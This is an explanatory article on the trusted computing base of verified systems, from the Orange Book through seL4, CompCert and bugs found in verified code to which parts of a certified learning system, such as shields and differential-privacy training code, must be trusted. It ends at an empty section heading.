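# The Trusted Computing Base of a Verified Learning System: What Must Be Trusted When a Learning Algorithm Is Certified

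## What a trusted computing base is

The trusted computing base (TCB) of a system is the set of all components and assumptions whose failure could make a stated guarantee about the system false. What belongs in the TCB therefore depends on the guarantee. If the guarantee for a shared computer is that nobody reads a file without permission, the TCB includes the processor, the part of the operating system that controls access, and the permissions an administrator entered. A word processor on the same machine is not in the TCB, because it can crash or misbehave without exposing anyone's files.

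The term "trusted computing base" comes from military computer security in the 1970s. Researchers in formal verification, who prove mathematically that systems behave as intended, use it in a wider sense.

### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the report of an expert panel, found that no commercial system could safely allow this. The panel worried most about a malicious user with a legitimate account, who could write a program to take over the operating system. Teams of friendly attackers had succeeded in every attempt the panel knew of. Anderson argued that even a failed attack would not show whether the system was secure.

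The panel favoured a design called a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson required any mechanism that does this to be tamperproof, to run on every access, and to be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

One of the report's examples shows how the requirements work together. On a Honeywell 635 computer with the GCOS III operating system, a hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But the program had to call the operating system's supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with that memory check suspended, so the check did not run on every access. The supervisor could not meet the requirements as the reference monitor either, because it and its supporting software came to 200,000–300,000 instructions,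 far too many for a complete analysis.

Anderson concluded from the second requirement that any programs the check does not cover are part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standards. Whether a component needs to be trusted therefore depends on what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended.

The report also said that certifying such a system would require a proof that the system is secure as modelled and a demonstration that the machine as built matches the model. The panel explicitly assumed, among other things, correct identification of users, physical protection and working hardware. It also worried about the programmers' tools. Someone had to either certify that the compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) contained no hidden "trap doors" or check its output independently.

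### The Orange Book

An early definition comes from Nibaldi's 1979 MITRE report, *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*, which defines the TCB as the totality of access control mechanisms for an operating system. The purpose of separating these mechanisms from the rest of the system was to reduce how much had to be proved. If the TCB contains everything relevant to security, only the TCB needs a proof. Nibaldi therefore advised designers to keep out of the TCB any operation that security did not strictly need, even if including it would make the system faster.

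The definition that became standard appeared in the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, traces it to a companion report that Nibaldi wrote in the same year. Until then, the government had mostly paid contractors to build secure systems. The new strategy was to publish criteria and let commercial vendors build products to meet them. The first edition of the Orange Book came out in August 1983 and the second in December 1985.

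In the second edition, the Department of Defense (1985) defined the TCB as all of a computer's "protection mechanisms", whether in software, firmware or hardware, that together enforce a security policy. A security policy is the set of rules about who may do what with which information. According to the glossary, correct enforcement depends solely on the mechanisms inside the TCB and on administrators correctly entering parameters, such as a user's clearance, so an administrator's mistake could also prevent correct enforcement. *DoD Standard 5200.28*, a list of the changes between the two editions, notes that the second edition replaced "tamperproof" with "tamper resistant" in its documentation requirements.

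The Department of Defense wanted the TCB to be as simple as its functions allowed, because confidence in it becomes harder to sustain as its code grows. It also asked for a design in which the elements outside the TCB "need not be trusted to maintain protection". A small TCB is useful only if this boundary holds, and keeping the TCB small also helps because evaluators can't examine the boundary thoroughly if there is too much behind it. Where a manufacturer had added security to an existing system, the TCB tended to spread over most of that system. Evaluators could then do little more than run tests, which can't be exhaustive for something so complex. In the best products, by contrast, the Department expected that most components could be completely untrusted.

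What the TCB includes also depends on the policy. In a general-purpose computer, it includes key elements of the operating system and perhaps all of it. In an embedded system, such as a controller inside a larger machine, the policy may concern things that only the application program deals with, in which case that program belongs in the TCB too.

The criteria ranked products from D, for minimal protection, up to A1, for verified design. A1 required formal methods for the design, but not a proof about the code. Lipner records that drafts had included a higher class, A2, for products formally verified down to the source code. The published book reduced that class to a speculative section on what might lie beyond A1. The Department of Defense cancelled the standard in 2002, but the current glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *trusted computing base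 (TCB)*, repeats the standard's definition almost word for word.

The word "trusted" misleads many readers because it means only that the guarantee depends on a component. A component is "trustworthy" if there is good reason to think it works. A cashier who steals from the till is trusted but not trustworthy. Listing a component as trusted therefore identifies a way the guarantee could fail.

### The meaning in formal verification

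Formal verification starts with a specification, which formally states what the system is supposed to do, and a mathematical model of the system. The proof shows that every behaviour possible in the model satisfies the specification.

The Bell–LaPadula model, which two MITRE researchers developed in the 1970s to formalise military secrecy rules, is an early example. It gives every user process and file a security level. A process may read a file only if its own level is at least as high as the file's. It may write to a file only if its own level is no higher than the file's, which stops a program from copying secrets into files that less-cleared users can read. The theorem is that a system stays secure if it starts in a secure state and changes only by steps that follow the rules. The proof is by induction on the steps, each of which leads from a secure state to another secure state.

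This theorem is true of the model, whatever happens inside any actual computer. To carry it over to a machine, Nibaldi described a chain of three further arguments:

- A formal top-level specification of the TCB's behaviour upholds the properties of the model.
- The program, in a language suited to verification, corresponds to that specification.
- The machine code that the compiler generates implements the program correctly.

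If one of these links has not been proved, the guarantee depends on trusting that link. Even with all three in place, a theorem can hold while the guarantee fails. Nibaldi observed that a wrong classification bypasses both rules of the model. If a clerk labels a secret document "unclassified", an uncleared user can read it without breaking either rule.

In formal verification, the TCB consists of whatever connects the theorem to the real system and whatever checked the proof. A typical list includes the processor, an unverified compiler, assumptions about the system's environment, and the specification, since proving that a system meets the wrong specification does not show that it behaves as intended. The developers of seL4, a verified operating system kernel, and CakeML, a verified compiler, have published such lists.

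In the Orange Book's sense, a security mechanism stays in the TCB even after someone proves it correct, because the security policy still depends on it. In verification, a proved component leaves the TCB to the extent that the proof covers it, and the proof's assumptions and the software that checked the proof take its place. The verification sense also covers a longer period, including tools that ran once, before anyone switched the system on, as Anderson's concern about compilers had already suggested.

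The software that checks such proofs is usually a proof assistant, such as Rocq (formerly Coq), Lean or Isabelle. A user states a theorem in a formal language and builds the proof, often with automatic search procedures. A small part of the program, called the kernel (unrelated to an operating system kernel), checks every step against a fixed set of logical rules. A proof that has passed this check is called a mechanized proof.

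The arrangement resembles a reference monitor. The search procedures can be large and have many bugs, because the kernel rejects any wrong step they produce. The kernel has to be correct, and kernels have occasionally had bugs.

A proof assistant also accepts axioms, statements that a formal development uses without proof. Some belong to general mathematics, while others describe the world, such as the assumption that a sensor's reading is never off by more than two per cent. The kernel checks what follows from the axioms but cannot check whether they are true. If the axioms contradict one another, every statement becomes provable, including the claim that a faulty system meets its specification.

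### Learning systems

Programmers write the rules for how an ordinary program behaves, but part of a learning system's behaviour comes from data or experience. The learner is the program that runs the learning algorithm, and the trained model is what it produces. The trained model may be a set of weights (the numbers that determine what a neural network does), an automaton (a set of states with rules for moving between them), or a policy of the kind described below. The word "model" can also refer to the mathematical model in a proof, which is different from a trained model.

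The learner produces the model during training, and people use it during deployment. In many systems, the deployed machine holds only the finished weights, not the learner.

In reinforcement learning, the learner improves by trial and error. The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of:

- a set of states *s*, the situations the system can be in;
- a set of actions *a*;
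- transition probabilities *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*;
- rewards, numbers that score what happens at each step.

"Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state. (A security policy, by contrast, is a set of access rules.) The value of a policy from a given starting state is commonly defined as the expected sum *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …, where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and the discount factor *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

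A cleaning robot has a battery that is either high or low. Cleaning on a high battery earns 1 point and has a 30% chance of leaving the battery low. Cleaning on a low battery has a 60% chance of earning 1 point and leaving the battery low. Otherwise, the robot gets stranded, loses 10 points, and waits for somebody to carry it back and charge it. Recharging earns nothing and makes the battery high. With *γ* = 0.9 and a high battery at the start, the policy "clean when high, recharge when low" has a value of about 7.9, and the policy "always clean" has a value of about −6.3.

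Anyone who knows all these probabilities can calculate the best policy directly. A reinforcement learner typically does not know them, so it tries actions, observes the resulting states and rewards, and adjusts its policy or estimates accordingly.

Suppose the manufacturer guarantees that the robot never gets stranded. Under the first policy, this is a theorem about the MDP, because only cleaning on a low battery can strand the robot. In a real kitchen, the guarantee also requires that the battery gauge reads correctly and that one round of cleaning never completely drains a high battery. Both conditions belong to the TCB of the guarantee.

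Some systems continue learning after deployment. The robot might keep adjusting its policy to each home while people are relying on it, and a proof about the policy it shipped with does not automatically cover later ones.

### Two senses of "certified"

People who work on safety and security use "certified" in two unrelated ways, one of which is official. The Department of Defense used "certification" for the technical evaluation of a system's security features, which officials carried out to help decide whether to approve the system for use in a particular setting. It warned that a good rating for a product did not mean that any system containing it was certified. Aviation and medical regulators also make approval decisions, and "regulatory certification" is a clear name for all of these.

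In the other, mathematical sense, a result is certified if a checked proof or a certificate backs it. A certificate is data that comes with a result and lets a simpler program check it. Suppose a program reports that 8,051 is not a prime number and supplies the factors 83 and 97. Anyone can multiply the two and confirm the answer without knowing how the program found them or whether its code is correct.

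## Listing what a machine-checked guarantee relies on

*Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025), a paper on a language for low-level code, calls the TCB the main threat to the validity of a verification result, so anyone who relies on such a result needs to list what its TCB contains.

### The procedure

1. Write the claim about the real system in one sentence.
2. Write the proved theorem beside it, with every hypothesis.
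3. List the components that the claim depends on. Kumar (2015), whose scheme appears in the survey *QED at Large* (2020), sorts them into formal models of parts of the system (such as a model of the processor), parts with no formal model (such as the linker, which joins separately compiled pieces into one program), and the tools that check the proof.
4. Ask of each component: could it misbehave in a way the proof permits, and so make the claim false? If it could, it is in the TCB.
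5. Note beside each item the evidence that it works, such as tests, reviews or years of use.

The question in step 4 is the same for an operating system, a compiler or a learner. Suppose the claim is "a faulty application on this controller cannot overwrite the operating system kernel", and the controller runs seL4. The theorem is that the kernel's code, on a formal model of the processor, follows a specification that keeps applications out of the kernel's memory. The proof covers every possible behaviour of an application, so a faulty application cannot make the claim false and is not in the TCB.

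Many network cards use direct memory access (DMA), which means that they write to memory without going through the processor's memory protection. The seL4 proof assumes that DMA devices are absent or behave properly. A faulty driver could violate this assumption by making the card overwrite the kernel, and the theorem would still be true. The driver and the card are therefore both in the TCB.

The procedure also has to cover the assumptions needed to combine two proofs. The Pancake developers proved properties of a driver's source code and proved that their compiler preserves a program's meaning, but they had no single theorem joining the two results. Until somebody proves one, the guarantee for the compiled driver depends on "the program" having the same meaning in both proofs.

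A guarantee can also depend on build settings. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes CopilotVerifier, which checks C code generated for runtime monitors. It uses the Clang compiler to translate the C code into a simpler form and reasons about that form, so Clang is in its TCB. The program's meaning could change if a user builds the product with other flags, another version of Clang or another compiler, and the developers leave it to users to prevent this. A useful TCB entry therefore gives the compiler's version and flags as well as its name.

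### seL4 and its compiler

The seL4 proof connects an abstract specification to about 9,500 lines of C. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the developers take for granted:

- **Assembly code.** About 340 lines in the Arm version handle entry to the kernel, exit from it and direct access to hardware.
- **Hardware.** The processor works as the formal model predicts, nobody has tampered with it, and it runs within its operating conditions.
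- **Hardware management.** The assembly code correctly manages the caches and the table of recent address translations, and these have no effect on the kernel's behaviour.
- **Boot code.** About 1,200 lines bring the kernel into a correct starting state.
- **Virtual memory.** The developers proved a set of conditions under which memory behaves normally while the kernel runs. People chose those conditions, and Isabelle cannot tell whether they left one out.
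- **DMA.** Devices that access memory directly are absent or well behaved.
- **Side channels.** The model includes every route by which information can leak.

The last assumption applies only to the proof of confidentiality, and the developers know that it is false because the model omits timing channels. The theorem remains valid, but anyone who claims that seL4 keeps secrets has to limit the claim to the channels in the model. The developers also assume that higher-order logic is consistent and that Isabelle checked this proof correctly, but they consider the other assumptions much more likely to cause problems.

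The theorem also applies only to certain configurations of seL4. According to seL4's *Verified Configurations*, none of these covers address translation for devices, the debugging and profiling interfaces, or startup. Enabling a debugging interface therefore adds it to the TCB.

The list of what seL4's guarantee relies on used to include the C compiler. The original proof stopped at the C code, so the guarantee for the running kernel depended on the compiler, gcc, and on the parser that translated the C files into Isabelle. Even a compiler without bugs could have undermined the guarantee. As Heiser (2026) points out, the meaning of C is ambiguous, so the compiler might give the code a different meaning from the one used in the proof.

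In 2013, Sewell, Myreen and Klein, in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, took both programs off the list. Translation validation means checking the output of one particular compilation, without proving anything about the compiler in general. Their method has three main steps:

1. Convert Isabelle's version of each C function into a graph of simple operations.
2. Convert the corresponding machine code into the same kind of graph. A tool in HOL4, another proof assistant, first translates the instructions into mathematical functions and proves that these match a formal model of the Arm processor.
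3. Ask an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions has a solution, to find a case where the two graphs start from equivalent inputs and end with different outputs. If no such case exists, the machine code does what the C function does.

Loops need an argument by induction, since the solver cannot check an unlimited number of iterations. The comparison also assumes that the C function never does anything the C standard forbids, such as overflowing a signed integer. The earlier proof established that it doesn't.

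The researchers checked every function that the earlier proof covered, as compiled by gcc 4.5.1 at optimisation level 1. The parser no longer has to be trusted because both proofs start from its output. If it had misread a C file, the machine code would not have matched that output. The guarantee now depends on the Arm model, the comparison tool and the SMT solvers instead of the compiler and the parser. The seL4 developers acknowledge that the two solvers, Z3 and SONOLAR, offer less assurance than Isabelle and HOL4.

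Sewell and colleagues first tried CompCert, a verified compiler. They found the result unsatisfactory because CompCert's proof uses a different proof assistant from theirs and its own formal semantics of C, so a mismatch between the two semantics could have gone unnoticed.

A check on compiled code also needs maintenance, because both the kernel and the compiler change. Trustworthy Systems' *Proving compilation correctness* reports a later version of the check for 64-bit RISC-V processors. But Spinale's *A Deep Dive into seL4's Binary Verification Story* (2025) describes a tool partway through a rewrite, with 64-bit Arm support still a goal. By that account, a user of seL4 on 64-bit Arm in September 2025 still had to list gcc as a trusted component.

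### CakeML and CompCert

CakeML is a compiler, for a language of the same name, that its developers verified in HOL4 down to machine code. The proof includes parts that most compilers take from elsewhere, such as memory management and arithmetic on very large integers. The developers have used CakeML to build programs that check the output of automatic solvers. For these, CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking* names three things that users still have to trust:

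- the formal definitions of the input parsers and of the problem being solved;
- the formal model of the machine, including its instructions, its memory layout and the calls to outside code, and the match between this model and the real system;
- HOL4, meaning its logic, its kernel and the computer it runs on.

If the definition of a parser is wrong, the program can correctly check the answer to a problem that nobody asked about.

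CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that, if compilation succeeds and the source program has no undefined behaviour, the assembly code has the same observable behaviour as the source. In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) followed a program through the compiler and looked for places where an error could still produce wrong code.

The guarantee relies first on the front end, which turns a text file into the formal version of C that the proof is about. Large parts of the parser and the type checker have proofs, but there are none for the preprocessor, the lexer (which splits text into symbols), or the step that simplifies the parsed program and adds types. The formal version of C is itself a human interpretation of a standard written in English.

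The verified part ends before the assembly code is complete. It produces a data structure that may contain pseudo-instructions, such as "copy this block of memory", and unproved code expands these into real instructions and prints them as text. An ordinary assembler and linker then produce the executable. The guarantee further depends on:

- the conventions by which CompCert's code exchanges values with code from other compilers;
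- the runtime library, including an assumption that requests for memory always succeed;
- Rocq's kernel;
- the tool that translates CompCert from Rocq into the OCaml language, and the OCaml compiler.

CompCert's developers can trust an operation such as integer division without proof if the processor or a library routine performs it. But if CompCert itself expands the division into simpler instructions, they have to prove the expansion correct, a difference that Monniaux and Boulmé noted as odd.

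Users can shorten their own list of trusted items by avoiding the features that need them. For example, CompCert has optional extensions without proofs, which the developers of a control platform for nuclear plants strictly avoid, according to *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026).

### Shrinking the trusted computing base

Shrinking the TCB means replacing trust in a large component with a proof or certificate and a small checker that many systems can share. The large component can stay in use because the checker rejects its mistakes.

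In proof-carrying code, for example, a supplier sends a machine-code program with a proof that it is safe, such as a proof that it accesses only the memory it is allowed to use. The recipient runs a proof checker before running the program. If the supplier's compiler has introduced an unsafe instruction, no valid proof of safety exists, so the recipient does not need to trust the compiler or the supplier.

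The Princeton system in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* has a TCB of under 2,700 lines, about a tenth the size of the TCBs in other proof-carrying code systems. Those lines contain the logic, the definition of "safe" and the checker. A single careful review of them applies to every program checked this way.

The figure excludes the compiler that built the checker and the processor that runs it, and a fault in either could make the checker accept an unsafe program. Line counts are also a poor measure of a TCB because some assumptions, such as seL4's assumption about DMA devices, have no lines at all, and because a very short error can invalidate a guarantee. Monniaux and Boulmé give the example of a programmer who wants an axiom that some natural number is below 10 but types "0" by mistake. The resulting axiom, that some natural number is below zero, is a contradiction that makes every statement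 provable.

A large component may also be safer than a small one. Some researchers want to remove the OCaml compiler, a large program, from the TCB by generating machine code directly from a proof assistant. Monniaux and Boulmé doubt that this is always safer, because OCaml's many users test its code generator far more thoroughly than a few verification projects could test a new one.

Connecting two proofs can shrink a TCB without adding a checker. The TCB of the processor-design proof in *Granite* (2026) includes a formal description, about 700 lines long, of what a set of RISC-V instructions do and what information they may leak. If someone also proves the software correct against this description, the description no longer has to be trusted, because an error in it would either make one of the proofs fail or not affect the combined result. The TCB still includes the models of memory and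 the outside world, Rocq's kernel, and the program that prints the circuit in a hardware language. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4's security proofs, explains that seL4's abstract specification was removed from the TCB for its security guarantees in the same way. The security theorems now apply directly to the compiled kernel.

### Where people have found bugs in verified software

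Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested eleven compilers over three years. They generated random C programs with their tool, Csmith, compiled each one with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. Csmith avoided programs whose meaning C leaves open, so any disagreement meant that at least one compiler was wrong. They reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested both crashed and silently produced wrong code on valid programs.

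Testers found six bugs in CompCert that produced wrong code, all in the unproved front end. In one, the compiled program evaluated "−1 is less than or equal to x" as false, although x was always 0 or 1. Two further bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. The model omitted an instruction's 16-bit limit on a number, so the proof did not rule out the offset −44,432, which CompCert generated and which does not fit. The assembler rejected the code. The testers also found a handful of crashes.

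After CompCert's main developer extended the proved part of the front end, six processor-years of testing with Csmith found no wrong-code bugs in the development version. The other compilers tested all had bugs in their optimisation stages, which Csmith was designed to test and which CompCert's proof covers. This is good evidence for the proof's value, though Csmith did not generate programs with floating-point arithmetic, strings or recursion.

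Monniaux and Boulmé reviewed later CompCert bugs and found none in the verified parts. Most were in the last stage, where unproved code expands and prints instructions. On four types of processor, for example, the code for copying memory mishandled cases where two operands shared a register, so CompCert produced wrong programs without warning.

They also found errors in the formal list of registers that each pseudo-instruction overwrites. The errors were harmless at the time because CompCert kept nothing important in the registers missing from the list. But a developer could have added an optimisation that used those registers, proved it correct, and still obtained a compiler that generated wrong code. The researchers found no bugs caused by the translation into OCaml or by axioms about outside code, even though academics have given these much more attention. They recommended checking the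 assembly model against real processors first.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. They read the code, wrote test cases, and simulated events such as lost or duplicated network packets and interrupted disk writes. They found 16 bugs:

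| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer (code and libraries linking the proved part to the operating system) | 11 | A crash while saving a snapshot of the data could destroy the old copy before the new one was safe |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool overlooked a message that the prover had crashed, and accepted any program |
| Specification | 2 | A client's check repeated a condition already known to be true, so it could never fail |
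| Protocols that keep the copies consistent | 0 | |

Nine of the eleven shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang. All eleven occurred in Verdi and Chapar, whose developers had not set out to prove that the servers would keep responding. A customer who took "verified" to mean that the servers would stay up would have been relying on an unproved claim.

The team searched for protocol bugs for more than eight months. A year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems contained 12 such bugs, although the systems are too different for a direct comparison. Fonseca and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because an error in proved code survives only if a matching error in the specification or the verifier hides it, whereas a single error in the shim layer is enough to cause a bug.

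The faulty components typically had only a few hundred lines, a tiny part of a TCB that also included the operating system and the verifier. The study did not look for bugs in the operating system or the hardware, so it is not evidence that those were sound. Its findings do suggest that short, project-specific code deserves close attention and that testing can find most of its bugs. The team's test kit, which concentrates on such code, detected 13 of the 16.

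Newer cases mostly follow the same pattern. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me, April 2026) describes tests of a version of the zlib compression library that had been verified in Lean. A passage quoted by jmason.ie reports no memory errors in the application code over 105 million runs, but two bugs outside the scope of the proofs. One was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, which every compiled Lean program relies on.

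*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries from the company CE Labs. Nine were in unverified code, including a byte-order error that caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal.

Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software (2026), which is in a public dispute with CE Labs, later reported three bugs in libcrux's verified code as well. Two were errors in the mathematical specification of an encryption method, and the third was in a correctness proof that the documentation described as complete. If the report is right, a component can't be taken off the list just because it is labelled "verified". Someone has to read the specification and confirm that the proof is finished.

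## Deciding whether the learning algorithm must be trusted

Formally constrained reinforcement learning uses formal logic to restrict what a reinforcement learner may do. *CertRL* (Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues, 2020) objects that these methods leave the implementation of the learning algorithm in the TCB. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), which presents one such method, describes its guarantee as "agnostic", within stated limits, to the choice of learning algorithm. Both statements are true because they concern different claims.

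Alshiekh and colleagues use a monitor, which they call a shield, to rule out unsafe actions. In one example, a learner controls the valve of a hot-water tank and looks for the water level that uses the least energy. The proof that the tank never overflows or runs dry covers every sequence of choices the learner could make, so a fault in the learner cannot make this claim false. The guarantee depends on the shield, the specification, and a simplified model of the tank that must allow for everything the real tank can do.

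Vajjha and colleagues call convergence to an optimal policy, one that earns the highest expected reward, the crucial correctness property of a learning algorithm. They note that the proofs behind constrained methods typically do not formalise it. A faulty learner could settle on a wasteful water level. The tank would never overflow and the safety theorem would still be true, but the controller would not be the most efficient one. The learner is therefore in the TCB for a claim about efficiency.

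Alshiekh and colleagues' convergence result is consistent with this, because they assume that the learner works and do not prove it. They show that a learner with a shield converges if its algorithm converges on ordinary MDPs and, in general, if it can observe the shield's state.

A guarantee that a controller is "safe and optimal" therefore contains two claims with different TCBs, and its writer should list them separately. In some systems, poor performance is also dangerous. For example, an insulin controller could respect every limit on a single dose and still give a patient too little over a week. For such systems, either the specification must include a minimum level of performance that a monitor can enforce, or the TCB must include the learner.

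### A bug that a safety monitor cannot catch

Suppose a system has one state and two actions. "Finish" gives 1 point and ends the episode (one run of the task). "Wait" gives 0.5 points and leaves the system in the same state. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting forever is worth 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 + … = 5 points, so the best policy is to wait.

A common way to find the best policy is to start with estimates of zero and repeatedly recalculate the value of each action. The new value is the immediate reward plus 0.9 times the value of the best action in the next state. Nothing follows the end of an episode, so the value of "finish" should always be 1. If a programmer forgets this case and the code treats the end of the episode as a return to the same state, it adds 0.9 times the value of that state to the reward for finishing.

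| Round | Correct code: finish | Correct code: wait | Faulty code: finish | Faulty code: wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.76 | 2.71 | 2.21 |
| Limit | 1 | 5 | 10 | 9.5 |

The faulty code assigns "finish" a value of 10 and chooses it, so the system earns 1 point instead of 5. The program does not crash, and its estimates converge smoothly. A safety monitor does not intervene, because both actions are safe.

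The faulty code finds the best policy for a different MDP, one in which finishing returns the agent to the start and lets it collect the reward again. A proof that the calculation converges would not expose the bug unless the theorem also connected the code to the MDP in which the system actually operates.

In an example this small, anyone can compare the estimate of 10 with the 1 point the system earns. In a large task with random rewards, developers often do not know what the best policy would earn, so a poor result may look like the best possible.

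### Four types of claim

Whether the learner is in the TCB depends mainly on what the claim is about.

| Subject of the claim | Example | Is the learner in the TCB? |
|---|---|---|
| Each action | The tank never overflows | No, if a monitor checks every action and the learner cannot interfere with it |
| The trained model | This policy never cleans on a low battery | No, if someone checks the finished model for this property |
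| The training procedure | Training protects the privacy of the people in the data | Yes, except for whatever a proof covers |
| A system that keeps learning | The robot never gets stranded, however its policy changes | No, if a monitor enforces the claim or someone checks every update before use |

When a monitor checks each action, the learner stays out of the TCB only while the monitor controls which actions are carried out. If both run in the same process and the learner can overwrite the monitor's memory, a fault in the learner can disable the check. The learner must then be trusted for the same reason as a network card that can overwrite the seL4 kernel. The monitor also has to remain in place after training. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that when a shield replaces unsafe choices with safe ones, the final policy may still contain the unsafe choices. If an engineer removes the shield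 to save computing time, the safety of each action depends on the learner again.

**The trained model.** A person or program can examine a finished model without knowing how it was trained. For the cleaning robot, anyone can look up the policy's entry for a low battery and confirm that it is "recharge". The check is valid even if the learner was full of bugs, as long as the robot runs the same policy that was examined.

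Many claims about models are statistical, such as "this classifier is right 95 per cent of the time". If the developers measure this on new examples, the result depends on the examples and the scoring code. It also depends on keeping the examples away from the learner, because a model that has memorised the test will score well even if it does badly on other examples.

Checking that a policy is optimal is harder without knowing all the rewards and transition probabilities. The main argument for optimality is then usually that the algorithm converges to an optimal policy, which makes the learner a trusted component.

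Some claims concern which data the training procedure used, or what it would have done with other data. Examining one finished model cannot settle these claims, because a faulty procedure could have produced the same model. For such claims, the learner must stay in the TCB except to the extent that someone proves its algorithm and code correct.

**A system that keeps learning.** A check on the shipped model does not cover later versions, so the operator can stop the learning, check each new version before the system uses it, or accept the learner as a trusted component. If the operator checks each version, the mechanism that blocks unchecked updates joins the TCB. This option isn't practical if the check takes an hour and the model changes every minute, and a monitor on each action may then be the only way to keep the learner out of the TCB. A claim that the system improves with use still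 depends on the learner.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy guarantees that a procedure's output reveals little about whether any one person's data went into it. It lets an organisation publish statistics or a trained model while limiting what anyone can learn about an individual.

The procedure has to be random. Let *M* be the procedure, and let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ in one person's record. *M* is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *A* of possible outputs,

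P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *A*) ≤ exp(*ε*) · P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *A*) + *δ*.

The parameter *ε* limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and *δ* is a small allowance for exceptions. With *ε* = 0.21, exp(*ε*) is about 1.23, so one person's record can make a result at most about 23 per cent more likely, apart from that allowance.

Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have a certain disease. One patient can change this count by at most 1, a limit called the sensitivity. A standard method adds random noise in proportion to the sensitivity divided by *ε*, then rounds the result. If the true count is 42, a program that does this may well print 42. A faulty program that omits the noise is not private, but it also prints 42, so nobody can tell from the number alone whether the program that printed it is private.

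Examining a model's weights also can't establish that the definition holds, because the definition compares the probabilities of outputs across pairs of datasets, while one set of weights is a single random result from one dataset. The claim is about the training procedure, so the code that trains the model must be in the TCB unless someone proves it correct.

The usual way to train a neural network privately is called DP-SGD. Ordinary training repeatedly computes gradients, which show how to change the weights to reduce the model's error on the training examples. DP-SGD adds two steps:

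1. Shorten ("clip") any example's gradient that exceeds a fixed length, which limits the influence of each example.
2. Add random noise in proportion to that limit, which hides the influence that remains.

If the noise is too weak, the privacy guarantee fails, but the model still trains and may well become more accurate.

### An audit that refuted a privacy guarantee

A privacy audit tests a guarantee by attacking it. The auditor trains models with and without a chosen example, then tries to tell which models were trained on it. If the guarantee holds, any attack's true positive rate minus *δ*, divided by its false positive rate, is at most exp(*ε*).

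Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, audited the published code for a variant of DP-SGD called Backpropagation Clipping. Its developers reported 98.9 per cent accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with *ε* = 0.21 and *δ* = 0.00001. The auditors proceeded as follows:

1. They took an image of a digit, gave it a wrong label and drew a checkerboard pattern in one corner.
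2. They trained 100,000 models on the 60,000 original images and another 100,000 on the same images plus the altered one.
3. They measured each model's loss on the altered image, a number that is low when the model gives the label it was meant to learn. If the loss was below 2.64, they guessed that the model had trained on the image.

They chose the image and the threshold with separate models, which they then discarded to keep the statistics valid.

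The guess was right for 4,922 of the models that had trained on the image and wrong for 174 of those that had not. The ratio of these numbers is about 28, but the claimed guarantee allowed at most about 1.23. After allowing generously for chance, the auditors concluded that *ε* was above 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value, with a probability of error below one in ten billion. They noted that 1,000 models, or about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claim with 99 per cent confidence.

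The code averaged the losses over each training batch of 4,096 images, which divided each image's contribution by 4,096 before clipping. The programmers wrongly assumed that this division came after clipping, so they also divided the sensitivity by 4,096, which made the noise 4,096 times too weak.

The developers accepted the finding and began to correct the noise. With the correct amount of noise, the model performed much worse. The bug had made the method look better on the measure that most people check, so good test results were no evidence that the code was right.

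An audit can refute a guarantee but cannot establish one. If the altered image had revealed nothing, another image or a cleverer attack might still have succeeded. Some newer audits need only one training run, and the auditor tries to guess which of many known examples the learner used. But as *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) explains, audits provide only lower bounds on the privacy loss. Users care about the upper bound, which has to come from a proof.

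A correct proof is not enough either if the code departs from it. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier implementations with very similar mistakes. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, later audited 12 open-source privacy libraries and found 13 violations. They ran each algorithm on two datasets that differed in one record, kept the random results the same, and looked for differences inside the program that its privacy argument did not allow. The bugs included:

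- **SmartNoise SDK.** A function limited extreme values in the data and then calculated its result from the original, unlimited data.
- **Synthcity.** With certain settings, the amount of noise came out as zero.
- **MOSTLY AI.** The program could use its privacy allowance twice and report using it once.
- **Private-PGM.** The researchers who invented one algorithm had used the correct sensitivity of 4, but the version in this library used a smaller number.

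The audit stopped at the first bug in each implementation, so there may be more. It found no violations in some other libraries, including TensorFlow Privacy and Jax Privacy. Cebere and colleagues report that most violations arise where programmers combine standard components, which are usually sound themselves. Some programming languages can prove such code private, but few practitioners use them.

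### Machine unlearning

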